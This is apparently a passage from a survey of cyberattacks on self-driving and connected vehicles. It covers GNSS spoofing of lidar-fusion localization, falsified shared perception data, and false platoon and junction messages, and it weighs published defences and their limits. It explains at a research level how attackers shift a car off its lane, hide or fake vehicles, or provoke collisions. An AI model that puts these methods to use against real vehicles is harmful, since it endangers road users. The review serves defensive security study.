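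But in 14% of the real windows, the shift passed 2 m and grew exponentially. This tended to happen when the filter and the lidar positioning were both relatively uncertain. Once the false positions had moved the estimate far enough, the correct lidar positions looked like outliers and the filter stopped using them.

Shen and colleagues used this finding to design an attack called FusionRipper, in which a car follows the victim and transmits counterfeit satellite signals. The signals first shift the victim's satellite-measured position by a small, constant amount. If the victim drifts noticeably within its lane, the filter must be giving the false signal unusual weight, and the attacker then increases the shift rapidly.

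A planner's safety margin offers little protection against these errors. In the standard Kalman filter equations, the calculated uncertainty, P, depends on the accuracy the sensors report and not on the positions they report, so P can stay small while the position estimate goes wrong. A probability-based planner that sets its margin from P would barely widen it. A worst-case planner with an error bound based on Apollo's normal accuracy of about 5 cm would also get little protection. A bound of 2.4 m, the shift that puts a car in the oncoming lane, would leave no usable lane.

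### Success rates and later tests

Tests of FusionRipper used six recordings of real drives and assumed that the attacker could follow the victim for two minutes. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average. The highest success rates came from choosing the best settings for each recording in hindsight, and rates were lower when the settings came from trial attacks on other recordings.

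Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *The Ghost Navigator* (2025), retested FusionRipper on Apollo data with larger errors in the spoofed signal. They also developed an attack that starts when the victim is accelerating or cruising at speed. They found that the filter relies more on satellite positions during acceleration, whereas Shen and colleagues had found that the inertial measurements had no significant effect.

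| Test | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper, best settings, lowest of six recordings | 97% | 91.3% |
| FusionRipper, settings chosen in advance, average | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Random false positions, one recording | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| FusionRipper, retest by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues | 59.5% | 45.5% |
| Attack timed to the victim's motion | 82% | 73.5% |

The gap between random and timed spoofing resembles the gap between random testing and Sadeghi's search, but FusionRipper doesn't need an exact error. The attacker decides when to act by watching the victim's drift. Errors in the false position with a standard deviation of 5.8 cm reduced success by less than one percentage point. With a standard deviation of 17 cm, the attack still worked in 84% of off-road attempts and 74% of oncoming-lane attempts.

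Real spoofing may be much less precise because, according to *SoK*, noise and incomplete knowledge of the victim's equipment often limit it to metres. Neither team transmitted counterfeit signals to a moving car. Shen and colleagues used recordings and simulations, including two in which Apollo hit a road barrier or a traffic sign. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues made a real vehicle running Apollo 6.0 hit a kerb, but they inserted the false positions in software and drove at no more than 4.5 m/s. It is also unclear whether cars from companies such as Waymo are vulnerable, because Apollo's was the only production-grade fusion filter available for study.

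### Checking the position against the lane

Shen's team notified 29 companies before publishing. By January 2021, 17 were investigating and one was working on a fix, according to an article by the team's first author in Synced (2021).

One proposed defence compares the movement implied by satellite positions with onboard sensor measurements. Each reading in a gradual attack can look plausible, so Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, track how any mismatch develops over time. On one dataset, their detector recognised both attacks within four readings of their start. A skilled attacker may still evade such checks by keeping the false route consistent with the car's real motion and the road network, according to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle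 Navigation* (2026).

Lane markings provide evidence that the satellite signal cannot alter. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, use a camera to measure the car's distance from the lane's centre and compare it with the distance implied by the fusion filter. Their detector, LD³, adds up the disagreement r over time:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + |rᵢ| − b),

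where b is the disagreement it tolerates. It raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. With b = 0.1 m and 20 readings a second, a steady disagreement of 0.15 m would add 1 m to the total every second. An attacker can avoid the alarm by keeping the disagreement below b, but then the car hardly moves from its lane position.

LD³ detected every attack in tests on recorded drives, with no false alarms, and stopped a full-sized test vehicle within its lane. It does not work without lane markings, but only 15 of 1,813 simulated FusionRipper attempts succeeded on unmarked stretches. The tests also covered an attacker who knew about LD³ and a separate attack on lane detection, but not a simultaneous attack on localization and lane detection.

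After an alarm, the car combines the two positions while it brakes. LD³ weights each source partly by the accuracy it reports, but an attacker may control that figure, so LD³ also gives less weight to whichever source shows the larger departure from the lane's centre.

The car then stops where it is, because it can no longer locate itself well enough to find the roadside. At LD³'s braking rate of 4 m/s², stopping from 26 m/s takes about 85 m and can leave the car standing in a motorway lane. Stopping the car is therefore easier than before, because an attacker only has to cause a disagreement large enough to trigger the alarm.

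## Falsified shared sensor data

An insider attacker can put precise errors into a planner's input more easily through collaborative perception than through sensor spoofing, because the victim's detection software accepts sensor data from other vehicles.

### Points, features and detections

Vehicles can pool their data at different stages of processing. In early fusion, they share raw sensor data, usually lidar points, and the receiver looks for objects in the merged point cloud. Early fusion gives the most accurate detections but needs over 100 megabits per second for each link, according to *SGCP* (2026).

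In late fusion, each vehicle detects objects itself and shares only the resulting bounding boxes, which typically takes less than 10 megabits per second. *A Survey and Tutorial of Redundancy Mitigation for Vehicular Cooperative Perception* (2025) describes the structure of the European CPM, which works this way.

Intermediate fusion shares learned features, the numbers that a neural network computes from sensor data before it decides which objects are present. These features form a grid over the road, called a feature map. The receiver combines the grids from all vehicles, and the rest of its network turns the result into boxes. Intermediate fusion needs less bandwidth than sharing raw points, keeps more detail than sharing finished boxes, and is the most studied approach, according to *Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2025). Its main drawback is that the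 vehicles need compatible networks.

As with other V2X messages, a valid signature doesn't show that the contents are true. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out that the attacker can change the data, in any of the three forms, before the vehicle puts it in a protected message.

With intermediate fusion, the insider also usually has a copy of the network that the victim uses, which is useful in an attack. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* that a manufacturer or service provider would typically train one network and distribute it to every participating car.

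### Adding and removing cars

Zhang, Jin and colleagues developed attacks that add or remove an object at a chosen place. To add a car to shared lidar points, the attacker's software calculates where the lidar's beams would have hit an imaginary car and replaces the real points with those. Removing a car is harder because other vehicles' points still show it. Reporting bare ground in the car's place worked in only about 5% of cases. Covering the car with false points in a shape that the detector doesn't recognise worked better. Against shared features, the software searches for changes to the attacker's feature grid that raise or lower the detector's confidence that an object is at the chosen place.

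The attacker has to send its data before seeing what the other vehicles have sensed at that moment, so the software prepares each attack from the previous frame. Preparing an attack on shared features took 89 milliseconds on average, within the 100 milliseconds a lidar takes to complete a scan.

The paper's introduction refers to 211 traffic scenarios, but the main results come from 300 simulated scenarios for each goal, with three to five connected vehicles in each scenario.

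| Shared data | Goal | Attack succeeded | Defence raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | Add a car | 86.0% | 83.8% |
| Raw points | Remove a car | 87.3% | 81.2% |
| Learned features | Add a car | 90.0% | 83.4% |
| Learned features | Remove a car | 99.3% | 83.6% |
| Finished detections | Add a car | 98.7% | 80.8% |
| Finished detections | Remove a car | 0.3% | Not tested |

The definition of success for adding a car is lenient, because any overlap between a detected box and the intended place counts.

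Attempts to remove objects almost never worked against finished detections, because the receiver keeps an object if even one honest vehicle reports it. A designer can therefore easily let messages add objects but never delete them. That rule is much harder to apply to raw points or features, because the receiver merges them before detecting objects. A car that the victim's own lidar has recorded can disappear from the merged result.

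The success of attacks on raw points also depended on who had the better view. In the version of the paper published in 2024, adding a car succeeded in 97% of cases when the attacker was within 10 m of the chosen place and every honest vehicle was farther away, and in 70% of cases in the reverse situation.

### Recorded drives at a test track

The team also collected data at Mcity, a mock city at the University of Michigan for testing connected vehicles. Three cars with lidar, satellite positioning and V2X radios played the attacker, the victim and an honest participant in eight five-second scenarios. The researchers applied the attacks to the recordings and used the results as input to Apollo. Attacks on raw points added a car in 87% of frames and removed one in 79%. Attacks on features added a car in 92% of frames and removed one in 95%.

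In one scenario, the victim was turning right on a green light and the attacker was more than 30 m away, with too few lidar points to create a convincing obstacle directly in front of the victim. The attacker instead created a moving car on a path that crossed the victim's, and Apollo cautiously stopped to give way.

In another trial, the victim was pulling out of a parking place while a car approached from behind. The attack hid that car for the first 45 of 50 frames. By the time it reappeared, Apollo could no longer avoid it and reported a collision. No cars collided, because Apollo was making its decisions from replayed data. The trials show that the attacks work on real lidar data, but they don't show how a moving car would have reacted from moment to moment.

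### Comparing maps of free and occupied space

The same paper proposes a defence called Collaborative Anomaly Detection, in which vehicles check each other's view of the road:

1. Each vehicle uses its own lidar to divide the area around it into free, occupied and unknown space.
2. The vehicles exchange these maps, which take about 10 kilobytes each, and adjust them for small differences in timing.
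3. The receiver merges the maps. It trusts its own map over the others and marks other disputed areas as unknown.
4. It compares the merged map with the detected objects. An object in free space may be an addition, and an occupied area without an object may be a removal.

The attacker can falsify its map too, but it can't change the maps of honest vehicles. Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that the defence detected 91.5% of attacks with about 3% false alarms. The rates in the table are lower, at 81% to 84%, because they are shares of all attempts, including failed ones. On the Mcity recordings, the defence raised the alarm an average of 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking.

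The check works only if an honest vehicle can see the place in question. In the right-turn scenario, the false car was in the victim's blind spot, and the victim learned of the deception only because the third car could see empty road there. Without the third car, that spot would have been marked "unknown" on the map, and nothing would have contradicted the attacker's data.

In the simulated scenarios, honest vehicles' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 m of the victim and 95.6% of the area within 30 m. Coverage would probably be lower while few cars have the equipment to share data. If the attacker and the victim are the only connected cars nearby, the victim can't check shared data about areas outside its own view, where that data is most useful.

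Tao and colleagues designed an attack that targets places honest vehicles see poorly. The attacker finds these places using the maps that vehicles share for protection, or estimates those maps from other shared data. The occupancy check detected only 32% of the objects added by this attack, compared with 83.5% for the earlier attack. It still detected 78% of removals, down from 90%.

An attacker can turn such checks against an honest vehicle without sending any false data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, designed roadside and vehicle-mounted objects that lidar detects from some directions but not others. One design uses parallel panels that let laser beams through from one side. An honest car on that side doesn't report the object but the other cars do, so the defence treats the honest car's data as false. Across several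 defences and datasets, this made the defence flag or suppress the targeted car in up to 88% of scenarios. The other cars then lose a good source of data, possibly the only one with a view of some hazard.

The proposed remedy is for each car to mark areas where its own data is doubtful, so that disagreements there don't count against any car. This reduced the attack's success by between 35% and 100%. A defence sensitive enough to catch subtle falsifications will also react to disagreements in unfalsified data, so making it stricter doesn't fully solve the problem.

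### Moving a car by half a metre

The occupancy check mainly tests for objects that appear or vanish. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies an attacker who neither adds nor removes objects but makes one real car appear up to 0.5 m from its true position. The attacker takes part in intermediate fusion with a valid identity and knows the perception network, but does not know the victim's tracker, predictor or planner.

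The attacker's software generates the features that its lidar data would produce if the car were at the false position. Honest vehicles' features still show the true position and would normally outweigh the false ones, so the software amplifies the false features, by a factor of two to three in the simulated tests. A small neural network then corrects the result. The whole calculation takes 36 milliseconds.

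In single frames from simulated drives, with shifts of 0.5 to 2 m, the detected box matched the intended one in 75% to 94% of cases. A match meant that the area shared by the two boxes was more than half the total area they covered together.

Small shifts in a car's reported position are hard for existing defences to detect. Moving a 4 m long car sideways by 0.5 m wrongly marks about 2 m² as occupied, compared with roughly 10 m² for an added car. Occupancy checks have to allow small conflicts because maps from honest vehicles never match perfectly. Checks that compare boxes treat two boxes with a large overlap as the same car.

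The defence in *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) compares whole feature maps and gives each sender a trust score. In these tests, the attack changed well under 1% of the map's cells, which numbered about 140,000. The attacker's average trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

Earlier attackers had to choose between avoiding detection and affecting the victim's driving. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Pretend Benign*, note that indiscriminate attacks produce many false detections, which other vehicles can easily contradict. Their attack avoids this by hiding errors in blind spots. But in a typical case shown by Zhang, Zhang and Mao, the nearest error was more than 20 m from the victim, too far to have much effect on its driving. A half-metre error in the data about a car in the next lane is also hard to notice, but it is close enough to affect how the victim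 drives.

### From a small shift to a false lane change

Shifting a neighbouring car's apparent position by half a metre is dangerous because the car seems to be moving sideways, even though the shift itself doesn't put it in the victim's lane. If a car driving straight ahead seems to move 0.5 m sideways over three frames, or 0.3 seconds, its apparent sideways speed is about 1.7 m/s. A predictor that simply continued this movement for another two seconds would place the car more than 3 m further to the side, which is almost a full lane width.

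Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested the idea on 102 cases from simulated drives and 45 from real recordings. Each attack lasted three frames, and the software recalculated the best shift in each frame. In the table, "danger" means the predicted path came within 3 m of the victim, which the paper treats as close enough to trigger emergency braking.

| Data | Attacker's access to the victim's predictor | Average error in predicted path | Danger |
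|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Full knowledge | 9.7–9.8 m | 25–46% |
| Simulated | Can only test inputs | 2.4–2.7 m | 19–28% |
| Simulated | Knows a different predictor | 5.1–5.3 m | 38–50% |
| Real | Any of these | 5.2–5.7 m | 7–11% |

The paper's headline prediction error of up to 10 m is an average for attackers who know the predictor exactly. The median in those cases was only about 3 m, so a minority of very large errors must have raised the average. A large error isn't necessarily dangerous. In one failed attack, the predicted path was off by 6.6 m but curved away from the victim.

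The attack also transferred well to a predictor the attacker did not know, because most of its effect comes from misleading the tracker. Danger rates may be lower on real recordings partly because the predicted paths there were more distant to begin with. Without an attack, their closest approach averaged about 7 m, compared with 4.6 m in the simulated data.

### Closed-loop results

Zhang, Zhang and Mao also ran closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator, because recorded traffic can't show whether a car would brake. The victim used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows down for vehicles ahead in its lane. The attacker was the only other connected vehicle.

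In 12 tests, the attack shifted a car in the next lane towards the victim's lane. The victim braked needlessly in nine of them, losing an average of 52% of its speed within a second. In the worst case, it slowed from 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h on a clear road.

In 10 further tests, a stopped vehicle stuck out slightly into the victim's lane, and the attack made it appear to be out of the way. The victim braked late in four tests. The time left before impact fell from 2.6 to less than 1.5 seconds, and some runs ended in collisions, including two at 12 and 13.5 km/h.

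The true rates are very uncertain because there were so few tests. If the tests were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 43% to 95% for needless braking and 12% to 74% for late braking. On some roads where the attack had seemed to work, the car did not brake when the team repeated the test.

The failed attacks show what can protect a car. In one, the false cut-in was so far ahead that the planner didn't react to it. In another, the attack altered only every other frame, so the stopped vehicle reappeared in the lane in time for a safe stop. A vehicle that blocked most of the lane would also be harder to hide, because shifting it half a metre would still leave it in the way.

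### Checking one object at a time

The existing defences caught at most about 13% of the multi-frame attacks. Zhang, Zhang and Mao therefore propose PoseGuard, which checks objects that could affect the victim's driving because their predicted paths come close to its planned path. For each object, PoseGuard compares the position estimated from all the vehicles' data with the position estimated from the victim's sensors alone. If the two disagree, it compares the vehicles' features in the small area around the object, where thousands of normal cells no longer hide the attacker's changes.

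*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) gives another reason to concentrate on nearby objects. Attackers target objects close enough to affect driving, whereas unintentional detection errors are more common far away. Much of the effort in a check that treats all errors alike therefore goes toward harmless ones.

With the threshold set to give 5% false alarms, PoseGuard detected 58% to 84% of the multi-frame attacks on simulated data but only 49% to 53% on real recordings. These figures are for the final comparison alone, when the earlier steps have already selected the right object. At ten frames a second, a 5% rate would mean a false alarm about every two seconds for each object that reached the final step, although the earlier steps should let few objects through. PoseGuard doesn't specify how the car should respond to an alarm, and if the car brakes every time, the attacker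 may still cause a needless stop.

PoseGuard mainly detects the amplification. When the attack omitted it, the detection rate in single simulated frames fell to between 9% and 15%, but the attack's success rate also fell, from between 75% and 94% to between 42% and 68%. Because an attacker can still usually avoid detection by accepting a lower success rate, Zhang, Zhang and Mao describe PoseGuard as reducing the attacker's options, not as a complete defense.

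### Which systems the results cover

The 2026 study covers only modular systems, so its results may not apply to end-to-end cooperative driving, which researchers are also developing. *OmniV2X* (2026), for example, feeds data from several sources directly to a learned planner, which might respond quite differently to a shifted car.

The attacker must also know a perception network, which is realistic if every car uses the same one. Different networks may not be much of an obstacle. In a test where vehicles with different networks translated their features into a common format, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases, compared with 73.3% when attacker and victim had the same network. The translation preserved the false position. However, all these tests used open-source research software, and commercial systems may have defences that their makers haven't disclosed.

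When cars share finished detections (late fusion), as they do with the CPM, an attacker needs no knowledge of the neural network. Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider attacks on late fusion trivial, because a shifted box can override the correct one when the receiver merges overlapping boxes. Late fusion protects a car well against the removal of an object it can see, but not necessarily against a small change in that object's position.

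### How each kind of planner might respond

The study did not compare worst-case and probability-based planners, so their responses have to be inferred from how they work.

Falsified shifts towards the victim's lane would probably cause false alarms in both types of planner. As in the earlier example, a car 1.6 m to the side that accelerates sideways at 2 m/s² needs about 1.3 seconds to close the gap. If the attack makes the car seem 0.5 m closer and already moving sideways at 1.7 m/s, the calculated time falls to about 0.5 seconds. A worst-case planner that had accepted the original gap might then brake. A probability-based planner would brake if the apparent drift raised the predicted chance of a cut-in enough, which is likely because many real lane changes begin this way.

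Shifts away from the lane make obstacles seem farther from the victim's path than they are, and the size of the safety margin matters more here. Suppose a stopped vehicle overlaps the path by 0.15 m and the attack shifts its reported position by 0.5 m, so that it seems to be 0.35 m clear. If the position error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, a probability-based planner with a 1% limit requires 0.23 m of clearance and drives on. A worst-case planner with a bound of three standard deviations requires 0.3 m and also drives on. With a fixed bound of 0.5 m, it would stop.

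The larger bound makes it easier to stop the car by placing objects at the roadside. With 0.5 m of clearance on each side, a car as wide as Apollo's default could not pass between two boxes at the edges of a lane narrower than 3.11 m. With Apollo's 0.4 m buffer, that limit is 2.91 m.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao found that the shifts added up to a tracking error of about 1.4 m, so even 0.5 m may be too little if the planner relies on the tracker. If the error were entirely sideways, covering it on both sides would require a lane 4.9 m wide. A worst-case planner could limit the problem by also bounding how far the tracker may move an object from where the car's own sensors place it.

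A worst-case or probability-based planner could avoid both the position its own sensors report for a vehicle and the position in the shared data. It would then still avoid the stopped vehicle, because the victim's lidar can see it. A false cut-in would still cause braking, since shared data could make an object appear closer. If only other vehicles can see a vehicle, the planner would have no second position to compare.

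## False messages in platoons and at junctions

A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow each other closely and exchange speed and acceleration data by radio. According to *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (Lyons, Boldrer and Ferranti, 2024), platoons reduce air resistance and fuel use most at gaps of about 5 to 10 m. At 90 km/h, a vehicle covers 6 m in 0.24 seconds.

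An ordinary self-driving car can leave enough room to react to what its sensors detect. A platoon follower has much less room, and its sensors register braking late, but a message from the vehicle ahead can report it immediately. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s², after a tenth of a second it has lost only 0.8 m/s and the gap has shrunk by 4 cm, which is hard to distinguish from sensor noise.

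### What a false acceleration does to the gap

In the design by Lyons and colleagues, the follower sets its acceleration to

k(g − d) + c(v_ahead − v) − kh(v − v_p) + a_msg.

Here g is the gap, d the target gap, v the follower's speed, v_ahead the speed of the vehicle ahead and v_p the platoon's agreed speed. The constants k, c and h are positive. The first three terms correct errors in distance and speed using the follower's own sensors. The last term is the acceleration the vehicle ahead reports, so an honest report of braking makes the follower brake at the same moment.

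Suppose the vehicle ahead drives at a constant speed but reports an acceleration f. The follower speeds up and closes in until the sensor terms cancel the false one, which happens at a gap of

g = d − f/k.

With the values from the paper's simulations (d = 6 m and k = 2.457), a false report of 4.9 m/s² acceleration shortens the gap to 4 m. Without the sensor terms, the same report would make the follower hit the vehicle ahead in about 1.6 seconds. A false report of braking lengthens the gap, which wastes fuel.

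The sensor terms don't protect the car if messages also supply the distance. In a simulation in *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the fifth car in a platoon received false data that placed the three vehicles ahead of it 80 m farther away than they were. It accelerated and hit the fourth car 53 seconds after the attack began. When the false data instead reported the leading vehicles' speed as a tenth of its true value, the fifth car slowed sharply and delayed the one behind by 3.87 seconds.

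### Driving without the messages

A follower can guard against false messages by dropping the last term and relying on its sensors, but it then keeps a less steady gap. Lyons and colleagues measured this effect with four small robot cars, a target gap of 0.5 m and a leader that kept changing speed. For the first follower, the standard deviation of the gap was 9 cm without messages and 6 cm with them. Its smallest gap was 25 cm without them and 30 cm with them.

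The loss is modest partly because the sensor-based controller is string stable, which means that a disturbance shrinks as it passes down the platoon. Many controllers need longer gaps to be string stable without messages. Some planners based on model predictive control also cannot easily drop the messages, because they need the preceding vehicle's predicted path as an input.

Another option is to estimate the false signal and subtract it. Eslami and Yu (2026) prove in *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* that the platoon's errors then stay bounded however large the false signal becomes, provided its rate of change is limited. A bounded error could still be larger than a 6 m gap, so this alone does not rule out a collision.

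### Limiting what a message can do

Lyons and colleagues keep the messages but limit their effect with a safety filter. The follower ignores the reported acceleration and brakes fully once

g ≤ (v_max/b) × closing speed,

where v_max is the top speed and b the maximum braking rate. With a top speed of 100 km/h and braking at 7.8 m/s², v_max/b is about 3.5 seconds, the longest that any vehicle in the platoon needs to stop. If the follower is closing in at 1 m/s, it therefore brakes when the gap falls to 3.5 m. Even if the vehicle ahead is already braking as hard as it can, the follower gains at most 1 m on it each second until it stops, so the gap is long enough.

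A second limit caps the acceleration that the follower will accept from a message, so a single false message cannot trigger emergency braking. An attacker would have to make the follower accelerate and also make the vehicle ahead brake.

The result is a worst-case guarantee that no follower hits the vehicle ahead, even if every message in the platoon is false and nobody detects the attack. The filter's uncertainty set includes every acceleration the vehicle ahead is capable of, so the filter already allows for anything a false message could report.

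The guarantee depends on accurate sensors, equally good brakes and an immediate response to commands. The last assumption matters at such short gaps because, at 90 km/h, a follower that starts braking 0.24 seconds after the vehicle ahead uses up the whole 6 m gap. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that real vehicles cannot change their acceleration instantly, but the proof leaves out this delay.

They compared the design with other controllers in simulated platoons of 11 vehicles. False accelerations replaced every message for 100 seconds, and then the leader made an emergency stop. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of three types of false signal, with attack detection switched off.

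| Controller | Safe during the attack | Safe in the emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control, 2-second horizon | 91–100% | 0–8% |
| Model predictive control, 1-second horizon | 100% | 28–54% |
| Earlier robust controller | 100% | 0% |
| Lyons and colleagues | 100% | 100% |

The earlier robust controller also limits the influence of messages, and it often kept the gap steadier than the other controllers did during the attack. But it failed in every emergency stop because its guarantee does not cover braking at the limit. The comparison shows that a worst-case guarantee depends heavily on which situations the designer included, though the simulated vehicles also matched the new design's assumptions.

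### Moving the liar to the back

A follower can detect a falsely reported acceleration by checking whether the report is consistent with the change in relative speed that its own sensors measure. In the design by Lyons and colleagues, a follower that finds a persistent mismatch stops using the sender's messages. The platoon then moves the sender to the back, where no vehicle depends on its reports, and the other vehicles resume normal operation.

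This works if somebody has corrupted the vehicle's outgoing messages but the vehicle still cooperates. A hostile driver could refuse to move. An attacker can also falsify the messages that vehicles exchange about their order in the platoon. In a platoon of more than three, two neighbours will usually contradict a false position, so the majority can overrule it. But a vehicle that falsely reports losing trust in the one ahead can become the new leader. Lyons and colleagues consider this a minor threat because it works only once.

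The lead robot car switched between reporting full acceleration and full braking every five seconds. With detection off, the second car moved closer and fell back but never hit the leader. With detection on, the second car recognised the attack within a few seconds, and the cars used an overtaking lane to rearrange themselves.

The robots measured distance with lidar but received the speed of the car ahead by radio, because their sensors were too limited to measure it. The attack did not falsify that speed, so the tests support the filter's logic but do not show that a follower could cope if its only source of relative speed were also falsified.

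### Seventy-six attacks in simulated traffic

Platoon studies usually examine one or two kinds of false message, but the simulation by Gaber and colleagues covers 76 attack profiles. Of its 1,870 vehicles, 374 were attackers. They ran the simulation eleven times: once without attacks, once for each of the nine groups of attacks, and once with all groups combined. Each run covered an hour of traffic with the same routes, attackers and random seeds.

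In the table, "linked to the attack" means that at least one of the vehicles was following a speed command based on a falsified message when it crashed.

| Attack group (profiles) | Collisions | Linked to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66 | 0 |
| Position and missing messages (5) | 74 | 1 |
| Speed (7) | 105 | 17 |
| Acceleration (6) | 62 | 3 |
| Heading and turning rate (19) | 75 | 0 |
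| Vehicle dimensions (18) | 66 | 0 |
| Replayed or outdated messages (3) | 61 | 0 |
| Message flooding (3) | 65 | 0 |
| False identities and ghost vehicles (7) | 76 | 7 |
| Attacks on specific safety applications (8) | 60 | 1 |
| All groups combined | 66 | 7 |

Only false speeds clearly increased the number of collisions. If collisions were independent random events with an average of 66 per run, two runs would typically differ by about 11, and every other group differed from the run without attacks by about that much or less. Four of those groups had fewer collisions than the run without attacks, but this doesn't mean that those attacks make roads safer.

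In one of the speed attacks, a stationary vehicle reported that it was travelling at 46 m/s. The vehicle behind was barely moving, but its software responded by requesting 18 m/s. Two seconds later, the moving vehicle hit the stationary one at 6.6 m/s. Any car with a working forward sensor should have detected the obstacle.

The combined run had no more collisions than the run without attacks, perhaps because the same 374 attackers were spread over all 76 profiles, leaving fewer to report false speeds. But it had 859 close encounters, in which vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding, compared with 794 without attacks. False vehicle dimensions also didn't change the number of collisions, but they raised close encounters to 861.

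These numbers are weak evidence about real crash rates, because the simulation had no message security and ran without its safe-speed check while message-driven commands were active. The 66 collisions without any attack also suggest that the simulated traffic was unusually dangerous. Gaber and colleagues tested one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

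### When a truthful message spreads the effect

In the combined run, a deceived vehicle also influenced another vehicle through an accurate message. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating at 1.9 m/s². Vehicle A, an honest vehicle, responded by moving off at a target speed of 1.16 m/s, and its next message accurately reported this movement. Vehicle B received that message less than a second after the attacker's false report, requested 2.79 m/s and also moved off. During the recorded interval, B acted only on A's messages.

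Checking A's message would not have helped B, because B's sensors would have confirmed that A was moving. B can protect itself only by keeping enough distance to stop if A does. The sequence may also explain some of the collisions in the speed run, which had 39 more than the run without attacks. Only 17 were linked directly to a falsified message, and the other 22 could be indirect effects or chance.

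Researchers often build test data by editing recorded messages, but Gaber and colleagues point out that they cannot observe such indirect effects this way because the recorded traffic doesn't react to the edits.

### Trust scores at a junction

A follower in a platoon can usually see the vehicle whose messages it uses, but a vehicle at a junction often cannot, and several vehicles there may have conflicting paths. *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework for a junction without traffic lights. A roadside computer lists approaching vehicles in order of arrival and tells each one which others to give way to. Each vehicle then chooses its own acceleration.

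Wherever paths merge, a vehicle must keep a margin

m = (distance to the vehicle ahead) − φv − Δ

of at least zero. In the simulations, the reaction time φ was 1.8 seconds and the minimum distance Δ was 3.78 m, so a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s had to stay about 22 m behind.

A fake vehicle can defeat this rule if it appears on the list between two real ones. The last vehicle keeps its distance from the fake one. When the fake one reports that it has moved ahead, the last vehicle follows and hits the back of the real vehicle in front.

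The roadside computer therefore gives each vehicle a trust score

τ = R/(R + P + h),

where R is evidence of good behaviour, P is evidence of bad behaviour and h is a constant. Old evidence gradually loses weight. The computer checks whether other vehicles can see the sender where they should, whether its first reported position is consistent, whether its motion is physically possible, and whether it obeys the junction's rules. Passing a check earns 0.6 points towards R. Failing adds 1,000, 100, 50 or 1 point to P, in the same order. Every vehicle starts with a score of zero.

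If the vehicle immediately ahead scores below 0.9, the computer adds a safety constraint for each vehicle further up the list until it reaches one that scores at least 0.9. In the example with the fake vehicle, the last vehicle would also have to keep its distance from the real one.

The same team extended the framework in *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024). In this version, trust also controls how fast a vehicle may use up its margin:

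rate of change of m ≥ −cτm.

With c = 0.1 per second and a margin of 20 m, a vehicle may let its margin to a fully trusted vehicle shrink by up to 2 m per second. The limit is 0.4 m per second at a trust score of 0.2, and at a score of zero the margin may not shrink at all.

### What the junction framework guarantees

Ahmad and colleagues prove that real vehicles keep the required distances despite fake vehicles and small falsifications. Their planner checks the worst combination of errors up to a limit ε, in metres for position and metres per second for speed. Allowing for these errors adds (2 + φ)ε to the required distance, or 1.9 m if ε is 0.5. The trust score affects how cautiously the vehicle approaches that distance, but even a perfect score does not reduce it.

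The proof assumes that

- the roadside computer is trustworthy;
- false data stays within ε, because other software rejects larger errors;
- attackers avoid collisions involving their own vehicles.

The last assumption may hold for an attacker who wants to get through the junction sooner, but it doesn't hold for one who has remotely hijacked someone else's car, or for the drivers in the earlier left-turn study who set out to crash.

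The 2023 proof also requires penalties large enough that a single violation lowers even the most trusted vehicle's score below 0.9. The smallest published penalty is 1 point, for breaking a junction rule. It is guaranteed to lower the score that far only if old evidence loses more than about 27% of its weight at each step.

In a simulated attack that combined fake vehicles with slightly falsified data, the 2023 version allowed a collision and the 2024 version did not. Adding trust to the 2024 planner also shortened average travel times by 17% to 20%, because vehicles no longer had to treat all other vehicles with the same caution.

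Fake vehicles can still hold up traffic by occupying places on the list. If a vehicle's score stays low, the computer lets others move ahead of it, but they may ignore it only if their own sensors find nothing there. This protects a real vehicle wrongly classified as fake, though the protection depends on how accurate those sensors are. In simulations of that mistake, 95% to nearly 100% of runs had no collisions when onboard vision was 85% to 95% accurate.

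Vehicles can also cause a jam without sending fake data, by driving abnormally slowly. In simulations of the 2023 version, two to eight such vehicles raised the average travel time to more than four minutes. Reordering the list to favour lanes without slow vehicles kept the average to 74 seconds or less.

### A false promise to give way

Vehicles can also exchange intentions, such as a plan to change lanes. No sensor can check an intention when the message arrives, but the sender's later movement may contradict it. *Intention Communication and Hypothesis Likelihood in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (Chahine, Firoozi and colleagues, 2022) presents a planner that uses this movement as evidence.

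The planner considers the announced intention along with several alternatives and predicts a path for each. After observing the other vehicle for a short time, it gives each intention a weight inversely proportional to the error in its predicted path. It then updates the old weight:

new weight = (1 − γ) × old weight + γ × weight from the latest observation.

The planner acts on whichever intention has the highest weight. Suppose the announced intention starts with a weight of 1, but at each update the announced path fits the observations only a third as well as the sole alternative. The latest observations alone then give the announcement a weight of 0.25. With γ = 0.6, its total weight falls to 0.55 and then 0.37, so the planner switches to the alternative after two updates. With γ = 0.2, the switch takes five updates.

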